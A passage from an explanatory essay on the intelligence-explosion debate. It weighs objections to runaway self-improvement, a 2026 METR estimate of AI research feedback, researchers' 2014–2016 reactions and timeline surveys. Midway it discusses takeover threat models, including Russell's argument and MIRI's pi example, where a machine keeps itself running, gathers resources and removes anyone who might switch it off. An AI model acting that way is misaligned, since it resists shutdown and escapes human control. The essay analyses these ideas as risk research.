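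Chollet also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He infers that there is no such thing as general intelligence, only specialised abilities.

MIRI replies that the real world contains only some of these possible problems and is full of patterns. For example, the rule "always say 73% heads" is perfect for predicting tosses of a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, but bad for most other coins. Laplace's more general rule is to add one to the number of heads so far and divide by the number of tosses plus two. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about 67%. After a couple of hundred tosses, it does almost as well as the specialised rule on the 73% coin, and it also works on a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. Neither rule can beat guessing on a fair coin, but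 Laplace's is clearly more general. People are more general still, since they can spot repeating sequences like heads-tails-tails. Human brains also work on the Moon, even though none of our ancestors lived there.

That rebuts the argument from the theorem, but Chollet's argument about culture is harder to dismiss. MIRI points out that someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner wouldn't recognise it as a way of cooling a house, and compares the difference in ability between 1517 and 2017 to the larger one between chimpanzees and people. Yet people in 1517 had much the same brains as people today. They lacked five centuries of accumulated knowledge, which is close to Chollet's point.

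An AI could start with most of that knowledge, because people have written it down. To go further, it would have to make new discoveries. MIRI's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which surpassed what human players had built up over generations after three days of playing against itself. But a program can find out who won a game of Go instantly and at almost no cost, while a chemist has to run an experiment. The example is therefore more relevant to mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many answers, than to medicine.

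Chalmers acknowledges a related weakness in his argument, which assumes that intelligence is a single quantity comparable between systems. If intelligence is instead a collection of separate skills, a machine might become superhuman at some kinds of research and remain poor at others.

### Slow steps

In *François Chollet*, an interview excerpt from AI Podcast Clips, Chollet accepts that self-improving systems exist. He says they typically don't explode, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

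Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Scientists spend 90 of them reading, thinking and writing code, and the other 10 waiting for cells to grow. If AI does the first kind of work 10 times as fast, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, an overall gain of about 5.3-fold. At 100 times the speed, it takes 10.9 days, a gain of about 9.2-fold. Even if the reading, thinking and coding took no time, the scientists would still have to wait 10 days, so the gain can be at most tenfold.

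AI research also involves waiting, because researchers have to test ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit on the gains from improving one component. Suppose training a model takes two processes whose computing costs add up, so that total efficiency *A* follows 1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂. If the two cost the same at first and AI makes only the second more efficient, the total cost can never fall by more than half. The authors call the result a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI also starts to improve the first process.

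A tenfold gain would still mean a decade of research every year. The slow share could also fall below 10%, since simulations might replace some experiments and robots might run others in parallel. If it fell to 1%, the maximum gain would rise to a hundredfold. The objection would hold only if some steps could not be replaced or sped up, which is plausible for clinical trials but less so for most computer experiments.

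Slow steps also weaken some predictions more than others. In Bostrom's terms, a "fast takeoff" from human-level AI to superintelligence takes minutes to days, a "moderate" one takes months or years, and a "slow" one takes decades or centuries. Waiting for cells or training runs makes a fast takeoff very hard to believe, but it is compatible with a slow one and with Chalmers's timetable of decades.

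### An estimate of the feedback

Philosophers couldn't settle the value of *r* by argument, and until recently AI contributed too little to AI research for anyone to measure *r*. In September 2026, Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors published a first attempt to measure it. Cunningham works at METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, and most of his co-authors are economists.

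They ask whether AI progress could speed up without any increase in outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*, and it corresponds to *r* above 1. In their basic model, *A* stands for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train an AI to a given level. It feeds back in two ways:

- Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. Bloom and his co-authors studied this effect in other industries.
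- More efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. This is the "core feedback loop".

The value of *r* is the sum of the two effects. The paper quotes Good's "unquestionably" but argues that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if bottlenecks weaken the loop.

The paper estimates the loop's strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests of AI ability. By the paper's estimates, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so it assumes that tripling effort triples efficiency. Tripling efficiency raises the index by about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must make AI useful enough to researchers to triple effective research effort again. The paper calculates that each point must therefore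 raise research productivity by at least 15%.

They have no direct measurement of the gain, so they estimate it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, seven points raise research effort by about 85% instead of tripling it, and each round of improvement is smaller than the last. They therefore conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough".

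Some of the uncertainties make a self-sustaining loop look even further away. The authors think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) suggests that AI may also be finding mainly the easy improvements, like a robot that picks low-hanging apples. In one test, AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run.

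Other factors suggest the estimate may be too low. The 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the latest models may be adding more per point. More capable AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more computing power and data, which make AI more capable still. The authors include this loop in a later version of their model but not in their estimate, partly because they expect it to work more slowly. It could push the total above the threshold even if the core loop stayed below it.

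The estimate therefore gives reason to doubt that an explosion was under way in 2026, but it is a poor guide to whether one will happen later. Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill made the same point about an earlier version of the paper in a July note for METR (2026). They called their numbers "very loose" and said they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

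Even a self-sustaining loop might not make machines better than people at science in general, because it only requires AI to be good at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think runaway improvement is more likely at first in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than across the whole economy. Progress can also be fast when the loop is too weak to sustain itself. AI has improved quickly because companies keep adding researchers and computing power, so rising investment, which the 2014 article mentioned only in passing, has so far mattered more than self-improvement.

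## How did AI researchers respond between 2014 and 2016?

AI researchers had discussed the intelligence explosion among themselves several years before Hawking and his co-authors warned about it. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, convened a panel of prominent researchers to consider the long-term effects of their work. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the panel's chairs, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems.

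The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, gave no probability and didn't say how many members held each view. They wanted the public to hear why scientists felt comfortable, but their report doesn't set out the reasons. Their description of the field suggests that one reason may have been slow progress. If so, faster progress would undermine the panel's doubts. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, a new way of modifying genetic material. Horvitz and Selman stressed that the biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI was making "relatively graceful" progress at a pace that its own researchers openly called somewhat disappointing.

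At least one member, David McAllester, disagreed with the majority. McAllester, a professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the group on long-term control. According to reports quoted by Slate Star Codex, he considered it inevitable that machines would learn to design better versions of themselves. He wouldn't commit to a date but said it could happen within a couple of decades.

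The panel was much more hopeful about science. Its members doubted that AI would undergo runaway self-improvement, but they expected it to have "great positive influences" on scientific research and discovery, as well as on health care, transport and education.

### How far away was it?

Four days after the BBC broadcast Hawking's warning in December 2014, the news agency AFP published reactions from several specialists. Ingham and Mollard (2014), in *Artificial intelligence*, quote Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds University, who said full AI would not come "in my lifetime certainly" and was probably many decades away. He pointed out that robots performed badly in open, messy places full of noise, movement and faces because they lacked the common-sense knowledge people use to interpret their surroundings. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University, admired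 the four-legged robots the American firm Boston Dynamics was building, but noted that a person still directed them.

Both were talking mainly about robots, while the 2014 article was about machines that trade and invent. A trading program doesn't have to move around a room. Common sense matters more in a laboratory than in trading, because somebody has to notice that a surprising result came from a dirty test tube. Cohn's obstacle was therefore a better reason to doubt that machines would soon out-invent people than that they would beat the market.

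Andrew Ng, who had founded the Google Brain research project and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, thought fears of "evil killer robots" were "overblown", according to a blog post, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2015). He compared worrying about such robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Ng's comparison implies that the problem could exist one day, since people might eventually settle Mars and overpopulate it. The main difference from the 2014 article's analogy of an approaching alien civilisation is timing, since the aliens were due in a few decades and nobody could say when Mars might be overcrowded. According to a commenter in an online discussion, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (2016), Ng thought both that human-level AI was ridiculously far away and that predicting more than five years ahead was useless. If that is a fair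 summary, the two opinions are hard to reconcile, because someone who can't predict more than five years ahead can't rule out human-level AI in ten.

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of *deep learning*, was less certain. Deep learning trains networks with many layers of simple units on large numbers of examples, and it had produced much of the field's recent progress. Erik Sofge interviewed Bengio and several other researchers for Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). Sofge wrote that Bengio's answer to Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons addressed the present "without slamming the door on the future unknown". One heading in the article is a remark that "we would be baffled" by a machine with a mouse's intelligence in the near future. Bengio had made a similar comparison in 2012 when, according to University Affairs'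 *'We haven't yet had an AI Hiroshima'* (2024), he called a mouse's brain infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm but added, "ask me again in 10 years".

Bengio gave a fuller answer a year later in MIT Technology Review's *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016). He thought people underestimated how much science remained to be done. He said a machine that learns from examples does improve itself, but very slowly. He answered "Absolutely" when asked whether it was still important to think about the eventual consequences of AI.

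MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) says that many people at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, including Bostrom, expected human-level AI later than the most-cited AI scientists did. The people most worried about AI did not rely on early dates. They argued that making human-level AI safe might take several decades of preparation, so the work had to start long before anyone could build it. Cohn's estimate of many decades is compatible with that argument and with the 2014 article.

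### Would a clever machine want anything?

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, argued that the frightening vision of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". He wrote that people assume a clever enough computer will have a will and create its own goals, but he considered intelligence and free will entirely different. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* quotes him alongside others who agreed. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and then head of AI research at Facebook, drew the same distinction in Popular Science. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that "being smart is not the same as wanting something" in an online debate that November.

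Tucker was also a sceptic, but he believed almost the opposite. He told Ingham and Mollard that the biggest barrier to AI was that machines lack the drive to survive, which evolution has built into people and which he considered key to intelligence. If he was right, nobody could build a superhuman researcher without first giving it something like a survival instinct. Etzioni's argument implies that engineers could leave the instinct out, which makes the prediction about research easier to believe.

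Russell took part in the same online debate as Pinker, and his reply doesn't require a machine to develop a will:

1. Engineers give a machine a goal, and the goal may not match what people actually value, because human values are hard to write down.
2. A machine that is capable enough will try to keep running and to gather resources, whatever its goal is, since both help it to succeed.
3. If the goal mentions only some features of the world, the machine will often push the others to extremes, and people may care about those.

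If a trading program's only goal is to maximise its profit, for instance, nothing in that goal rules out trades that damage the market. In MIRI's more extreme example, a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would turn all available resources into computers and remove anyone who might switch it off.

Pinker and Etzioni argued against the idea that machines will come to want power. Their arguments don't address Russell's, because his machine never acquires a new goal. LeCun's argument does, because it is about engineering. In a Facebook post quoted by Muehlhauser, LeCun wrote that a machine could take over the world only if its builders made many stupid mistakes at once, as if they had built a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. City AM's *Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity* reported that he told Quora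 users he didn't consider the danger impossible but that "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen". Neither he nor Russell thought superhuman machines were impossible, but they disagreed about how hard it is to specify a safe goal. LeCun expected ordinary engineering care to be enough, while Russell thought the whole field would have to change its aims.

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University who became president of the AAAI, took a position between the two. He disliked the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, joked that it made AI researchers sound as if they worked with "Smartonium", which would blow up if they put enough of it in one place. He argued that an explosion would require a system to repeat four steps:

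1. It carries out experiments on the world.
2. The experiments reveal simple patterns that let it solve problems which would otherwise take far too long to compute.
3. It designs and builds new computing devices and algorithms.
4. It gives its new designs the resources and autonomy to do all this for themselves.

Dietterich thought that only the last of the four steps posed a danger of a chain reaction. He knew of no system that had carried out that step, but he couldn't rule out an intelligence explosion if one did so often enough. He proposed limiting the resources that an automated designer can pass on to the systems it designs, as engineers routinely do when they test new devices. This precaution is sensible, but it depends on everyone taking it, and a company that profits from a system's designs has a reason to give that system more computing power.

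### Performance and competence

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, argued that people were misreading recent progress. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) began with the words "think" and "intelligence", which he called suitcase words because people pack many meanings into them. His main example was a program that could label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can write that label can also do much more with the picture, such as guess whether the baby is about to drop the toy, but the program could only write the label. People who see good performance on one task naturally assume the general competence that would accompany it in a human. Brooks compared this to seeing a more efficient petrol engine and concluding that faster-than-light travel is coming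 soon.

His essay was one of nearly 200 that the website Edge published in January 2015 in answer to the question of what to think about machines that think. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* includes excerpts from other computer scientists who made similar points. Seth Lloyd called deep learning broad in the data it uses but "conceptually shallow". Marti Hearst noted that speech recognition had improved through data, storage and fast networks, without any breakthrough in understanding how people think.

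Brooks's argument applies better to research than to trading, though he mentioned neither. A program that predicts prices a little better than its rivals makes money even if it has no general knowledge of companies. Research is harder to do without general competence, because it involves new problems that the system hasn't practised.

Brooks also acknowledged that experts had misjudged his own example, an image-labelling program that worked much better than AI specialists would have predicted five years earlier. Deep learning descended from a training method that many researchers had wrongly written off over the previous thirty years. Brooks used this history to show that nobody knew how long the next advance would take, which is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of either early or late dates.

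Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist whose talk opened the November debate, went further and called AI a myth. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) accepted the algorithms themselves, and had been chief scientist of a company whose face-recognition technology Google bought, but he objected to presenting them as independent minds. Translation software, for example, works by matching new text against millions of phrases already translated by people, and it needs fresh examples every day as slang and current events change. He complained that the software's makers took the translators' work without paying for it and then presented the result as the machine's own achievement.

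Lanier's complaint is relevant to any claim that machines out-invent people, because a system that recombines published research owes much of its success to the researchers who wrote it. But human inventors rely on earlier work too, and a drug that nobody had thought of would still be new. His argument is more about who should get the credit and the money than about whether machines could make discoveries.

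### What would count as evidence?

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI specialist and philosopher in Paris, called Hawking's warning "over the top". He told Ingham and Mollard that there was "no data to back" Hawking's opinion that technology would develop separately from humans. Mathieu Lafourcade, who worked on language and AI at the University of Montpellier, found the warning a little apocalyptic. He said machines already played better chess than people, but this didn't make them more intelligent.

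Ganascia was right about the lack of data. No AI system in 2014 was developing without human help, so nobody could have measured how one behaves. The disagreement was about what justifies a warning. Russell wrote that a convincing argument for a more than infinitesimal risk was enough, and Tegmark's comparison with fire insurance implies the same. Hawking told the BBC that machines *will* take off on their own, and that stronger claim needs more than an argument that they might.

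Some critics thought the warnings relied on little more than extending a trend. The physicist Lee Smolin was puzzled that people worried about AI seemed to offer only a prediction based on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Neil Gershenfeld of MIT expected AI's rapid growth to level off, as exponential growth usually does at about the time people start to notice it. MIRI denied making the argument that Smolin described. It replied that some parts of AI had progressed quickly and others hadn't, and that most had no good measure of progress from which to draw a curve. Lanier objected that accelerating progress doesn't show that a goal is near unless we know how far away it is.

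Russell replied to confident sceptics that someone may think of how to do something only hours after an expert calls it impossible. For example, on 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on the atom, dismissed the idea of getting power from it as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Russell chose this example knowing how it ended, and experts have dismissed many other ideas that did fail. Szilard took more than five years to demonstrate the nuclear reaction needed for a chain reaction. The example is a good reason not to be certain that human-level AI is centuries away, but it doesn't make an early date more likely.

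### The complaint about standing

Many journalists asked whether the people giving the warnings knew anything about AI. Ramez Naam, who had managed AI researchers, pointed out in May 2015 on the economics blog Marginal Revolution that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, and quoted several people who were. Sofge had made the same argument in January, writing that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them. LeCun told Sofge that most people who asked how to stop an AI from removing its own safeguards were not AI researchers or even computer scientists. In March, *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015), in the business magazine Fortune, contrasted the dismissals with Gates's remark that he didn't understand why some people weren't concerned.

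The complaint was fair as a description of Musk, Gates and Hawking's later interviews, but less so of the 2014 article, which Russell had co-written. LeCun was probably right about most of the people who asked him that question, but Russell and Dietterich had written about closely related problems.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Naam on Slate Star Codex with a list of prestigious researchers who took either superintelligence or its dangers seriously. It begins with Russell and includes several others who had committed themselves on timing:

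- Richard Sutton, co-author of the most-used textbook on *reinforcement learning*, in which programs learn from rewards, saw "certainly a significant chance" of human-level AI within his audience's lifetimes.
- Jürgen Schmidhuber, who built some of the most advanced neural networks of the time, argued that an intelligence explosion would come within a few decades if trends continued.
- Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, had since 2006 taken seriously the possibility of superhuman AI in perhaps 20 to 30 years.

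Alexander included only people who had made strong statements of this kind, and Naam's list was selective in the opposite direction. The two lists therefore show that well-informed people disagreed, but not what most researchers thought. That required surveying a broad sample of researchers, as Etzioni tried to do in 2016.

Alexander didn't think the two sides were far apart. He read the sceptics as repeatedly arguing that nobody was close to human-level AI or could see an obvious path to it, and that banning AI research would be idiotic. He agreed with both points, and said that the leaders of the movement concerned about AI risk did too. His reading is largely right about Bengio, but it plays down a real dispute with LeCun and Brooks, who thought the danger was unlikely or badly conceived, not just distant.

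### A change of mood

Selman helped to write the sceptical report of 2009. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for the Future of Life Institute, he recalls that the panel found the warnings too alarmist and saw no urgent need to act. Five years later, he reported a "change in sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers", because progress appeared to be accelerating dramatically.

His main reason was that machine perception had started to work after more than fifty years of effort. Researchers had developed methods for reasoning and planning that assumed some other system would identify what was in front of the machine, but for decades no system could do this. He described even Stanley, the Stanford car that drove itself in 2005, as driving around "blind". Once programs could recognise objects and speech, engineers could combine them with the older methods, which made many earlier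 advances more useful.

Selman also gave credit to deep learning. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but it needed far more computing power and data before it worked well. He took this as support for Moravec's view that hardware had been holding AI back, and noted that researchers in the field hadn't predicted the advance. Commercial interest in AI from companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu was far greater than ever before.

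Cohn and Selman drew nearly opposite conclusions from the same technology. Cohn focused on how noise and movement still confused robots, while Selman focused on the progress of machines that had recently been unable to see or hear at all. Selman agreed that common sense remained unsolved. He used a test sentence from Etzioni: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." People immediately understand that the table was made of Styrofoam because they know what happens when a heavy object hits a flimsy one. A program that relies only on grammar can't determine whether "it" means the ball or the table.

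Selman did not say how large his "good fraction" was, and an institute founded to reduce the risks of AI was likely to attract researchers who already took those risks seriously. Still, he was revising the general view of a panel he had chaired, and he gave reasons specific enough for others to check.

In January 2015 the same institute invited researchers to sign an open letter that it had circulated at a conference in Puerto Rico. *AI Magazine*, the AAAI's journal, later printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), when it had nearly 7,000 signatures. The four people who wrote the 2014 article all signed, as did Musk, LeCun, Etzioni, Bengio and Dietterich. The founders of Vicarious, an AI company in which Musk had invested, also signed, although Sofge had concluded after questioning them that the company was doing nothing about superintelligence.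 The magazine's printed list of early signatories does not include Ng or Brooks.

Such different people could sign the letter because it commits them to so little. It describes AI research as progressing steadily and its effect on society as likely to grow. It calls for more work on making AI systems "do what we want them to do", but includes no date and doesn't mention superintelligence. The longer document that accompanied it discusses losing control of superintelligent machines as one of many subjects for research.

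The letter reuses the 2014 article's sentence about civilisation being a product of human intelligence, but replaces the passage about AI outsmarting markets and out-inventing researchers with a hope about what people might achieve when "the tools AI may provide" magnify their intelligence. In this version, human researchers still do the inventing, with better tools. LeCun's and Etzioni's signatures therefore don't show that they supported the article's stronger prediction.

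By 2016, a self-described doctoral student in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory thought that the leading sceptics were becoming less sceptical. In a comment in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, the student wrote that Bengio, LeCun and Ng had all shifted their views on the issue. This is one person's impression, and the comment doesn't explain how their views had changed.

### Who disputed the claims about markets and research?

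Hardly anyone in these exchanges addressed the two predictions directly. The table shows which claim each critic contested and anything they contributed on markets or invention.

| Critic | Claim contested | On markets or invention |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel, 2009 | Intelligence explosion and loss of control | Expected AI to benefit scientific discovery |
| Cohn, 2014 | That full AI would come soon | Nothing |
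| Tucker, 2014 | That full AI was close, since machines lack a drive to survive | Nothing |
| Ganascia, 2014 | That AI would develop on its own | Nothing |
| Lanier, 2014 | That AI is a mind or the real source of danger | Machine output depends on unpaid human work |
| Pinker, 2014 | That intelligent machines would want power | Nothing |
| Etzioni | That intelligence brings autonomy | Nothing |
| LeCun | That AI would be dangerous, or soon | Nothing |
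| Ng, 2015 | That AI would be dangerous soon | Nothing |
| Littman | That computers would "wake up" and turn on people | Feared trading programs crashing the economy |
| Brooks, 2015 | That recent progress shows general competence | Nothing |
| Norvig, 2015 | That more intelligence solves any problem | Some problems defeat any intelligence |
| Dietterich, 2015 | That an explosion could start by itself | Saw no explosion risk in machine experiments and design alone |
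| Bengio, 2016 | That AI was close and would improve itself quickly | Contested only the pace of self-improvement |

None of these critics argued that machines would be unable to outsmart financial markets. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, came closest to the subject. Marginal Revolution quotes him dismissing the idea of computers waking up and naming "algorithmic traders crashing the economy" as a reasonable near-term concern. He was worried about programs that trade badly, or that each trade sensibly but together cause a crash, rather than about a program that trades exceptionally well.

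MIRI also used trading as an example when it answered the writer Kevin Kelly, who had claimed in the November debate that AIs had not yet made a decision that their human creators regretted. It cited Knight Capital, a firm whose automated trading programs nearly bankrupted it before anyone could react. Selman's slides mention trading systems only as one reason it would be hard to restrict autonomous software. Researchers on both sides knew that computers already traded, but they discussed this as a question of safety and control.

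Researchers discussed invention more, mostly through the idea that AI could improve itself. The AAAI panel doubted that this would become a runaway process, and Bengio thought it would be very slow. In a joint article on the growing concern about AI later in 2015, Dietterich and Horvitz argued that a runaway chain reaction contradicted what computer scientists knew about the limits on learning and reasoning. They allowed that machines that redesigned themselves might still make large jumps in ability. These arguments concerned how fast AI research could go and did not address whether a machine could find a better battery or a new theorem.

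Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google and Russell's co-author on *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, gave the only general reason to doubt the power of a superhuman inventor. In the essay MIRI excerpted, he complained that Good's argument treats intelligence as a "monolithic superpower". Norvig had recently spent an hour reading and thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and he was fairly sure that a mind a thousand times faster would have failed too. He added that some problems need so much computation that cleverness cannot solve them.

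Norvig's example is persuasive about politics, where people want incompatible things, but weaker for most of science, where the obstacle is more often that nobody has found the answer yet. His point about computation applies to every mind. If no possible computer can solve a problem, human researchers can't either, so the limit doesn't stop a machine from overtaking them on everything else.

Joscha Bach, an AI researcher then at MIT, stated the prediction about research more strongly than the 2014 article had. He wrote for the same collection that AI "is going to replace" inventors, engineers and scientists, among others, though not instantly. He gave no date. In their own essay, DeepMind's founders, including Legg, expressed the more modest hope that AI would help people invent new technologies.

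AI researchers didn't address the prediction about financial markets and scientific research because newspapers asked them about killer robots and the end of humanity, the parts of the warnings that had made headlines. The prediction was also worded as something "one can imagine", which gave them little to dispute. Their silence therefore shouldn't count as agreement. Nobody in these exchanges named a return on investment or a kind of discovery that would have shown the prediction to be right or wrong.

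## What did surveys of AI researchers find?

Researchers who write essays or talk to journalists may not be typical of their field, so several groups have asked larger samples when machines will match or beat people. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports one such survey and reprints results from four smaller polls, the oldest conducted by the AI pioneer Donald Michie in 1972. The largest series began with *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The research group AI Impacts ran another round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

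The table also covers Etzioni's 2016 survey, Walsh's survey in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), and a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel includes AI experts and *superforecasters*, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. Where the last column gives a year, respondents saw a 50% chance of the event happening by then.

| Survey | Respondents (response rate) | What they forecast | Result |
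|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 computer scientists (not reported) | Computing with intelligence "at adult human level" | 18% said 20 years or less |
| AI@50 conference, 2006 | 123 participants (not reported) | Machines that simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% said over 50 years, 41% never |
| Baum and co-authors, 2009 | 21 conference participants (unknown) | Nobel-level research | 2045 |
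| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 conference participants (41%) | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 (31%) | HLMI: does most professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited researchers only | 29 of 100 (29%) | The same | 2050 |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 of 193 AAAI fellows (41%) | Superintelligence | 7.5% said within 25 years, 25% never |
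| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | HLMI: does every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | A subset of the 352 | Full automation of labour: the same for every occupation | 2138 |
| Walsh, 2017 | 200 AI experts and 101 roboticists (not reported) | HLMI as Müller and Bostrom define it | 2061 (AI), 2065 (robotics) |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 (not reported here) | HLMI and full automation, as in 2016 | 2060 and 2164 |
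| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | The same | 2047 and 2116 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 2,052 of 19,874 (10%), of whom 1,580 counted | The same | 2042 and 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts and superforecasters (not reported) | AGI: beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters), if it comes before 2100 |

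Müller and Bostrom define HLMI as a machine that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person, while Grace and colleagues require it to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Walsh used the easier definition, so his AI experts should have given an earlier date than the 2016 respondents, but both groups gave 2061. Walsh's sample may have been more cautious, or many respondents may have had a general idea of human-level AI in mind and paid little attention to the exact wording.

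### Polls before 2014

Michie polled British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. Of these, 18% expected machines to reach adult-level intelligence within 20 years, and 44% expected it to take 50 years or more. The reprinted results add up to only 62%, so more than a third of the answers are missing. Four decades before Hawking's warning, Michie also asked about the risk that machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

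At the AI@50 conference, which marked 50 years since the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that launched the field, 41% of the audience members who voted said machines would never simulate "every other aspect of human intelligence". The audience included many prominent researchers. Some voters may have taken that phrase to include emotion or consciousness, so their answers don't show that they ruled out a machine that does research.

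Respondents to the survey by Baum and his co-authors gave even odds that a machine could pass a third-grade school exam by 2030, pass for human in conversation by 2040, and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. The Nobel forecast is the closest any of these early polls came to the 2014 sentence about out-inventing human researchers. But it comes from 21 people at a conference for those who wanted to build AGI, who were probably more optimistic than the field as a whole.

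The same problem affects Müller and Bostrom's best-known result, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040. They surveyed four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living AI researchers. The AGI group had the highest response rate and supplied 72 of the 170 responses. Its median date was 2040, while the other groups' medians were between 2048 and 2050.

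The 29 most-cited researchers who replied, probably the best guide to established opinion at the time, gave a median of 2050. Their mean was 2072, because the form accepted years up to 5000 and a few very late answers raise a mean.

Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon after HLMI a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The most-cited group gave a 5% chance of this within two years and a 50% chance within thirty. The AGI group's figures were 15% and 90%. A 50% chance of HLMI by 2050, followed by a 50% chance of superintelligence within thirty years, implies roughly a one-in-four chance of superintelligence by 2080, or somewhat more if HLMI might also arrive after 2050 and lead to it quickly. Established researchers therefore saw a real chance that the machines described in the 2014 article would exist this century, but few expected them to arrive soon after HLMI.

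### The 2016 survey

Grace and colleagues avoided relying on enthusiastic conference-goers by writing to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Their invitation didn't mention the survey's subject.

Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2061 at 95%, 50% and 5%. The average is 50%, so the combined forecast is 2061, although two of the three strongly disagree with it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls, which can change the result. For example, the averaged curve for the full automation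 of labour reaches 50% after 122 years, whereas the median answer in the same paper is 100 years.

The averaged curve gave a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it in 30 years, and those from North America in 74. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference.

The survey also asked about 32 specific milestones, a few of which involve research. Respondents expected a machine to work out the physical laws of a virtual world by experimenting in it in about 15 years, and to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for students, in about 34. The most demanding research milestone was to routinely devise and prove, without help, theorems that top journals would publish. Respondents expected that to take about 43 years, until 2059, but AI's mathematical results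 in 2026 already suggest that date is too late.

A smaller group of respondents estimated when machines could take over four jobs, including AI researcher. The forecasts for that job were 80 years for respondents from Europe, 109 for those from Asia and 124 for those from North America. These answers are hard to reconcile with the forecast for HLMI. HLMI would do every task better than people, including AI research, so machines can't take decades longer to be able to take over that job.

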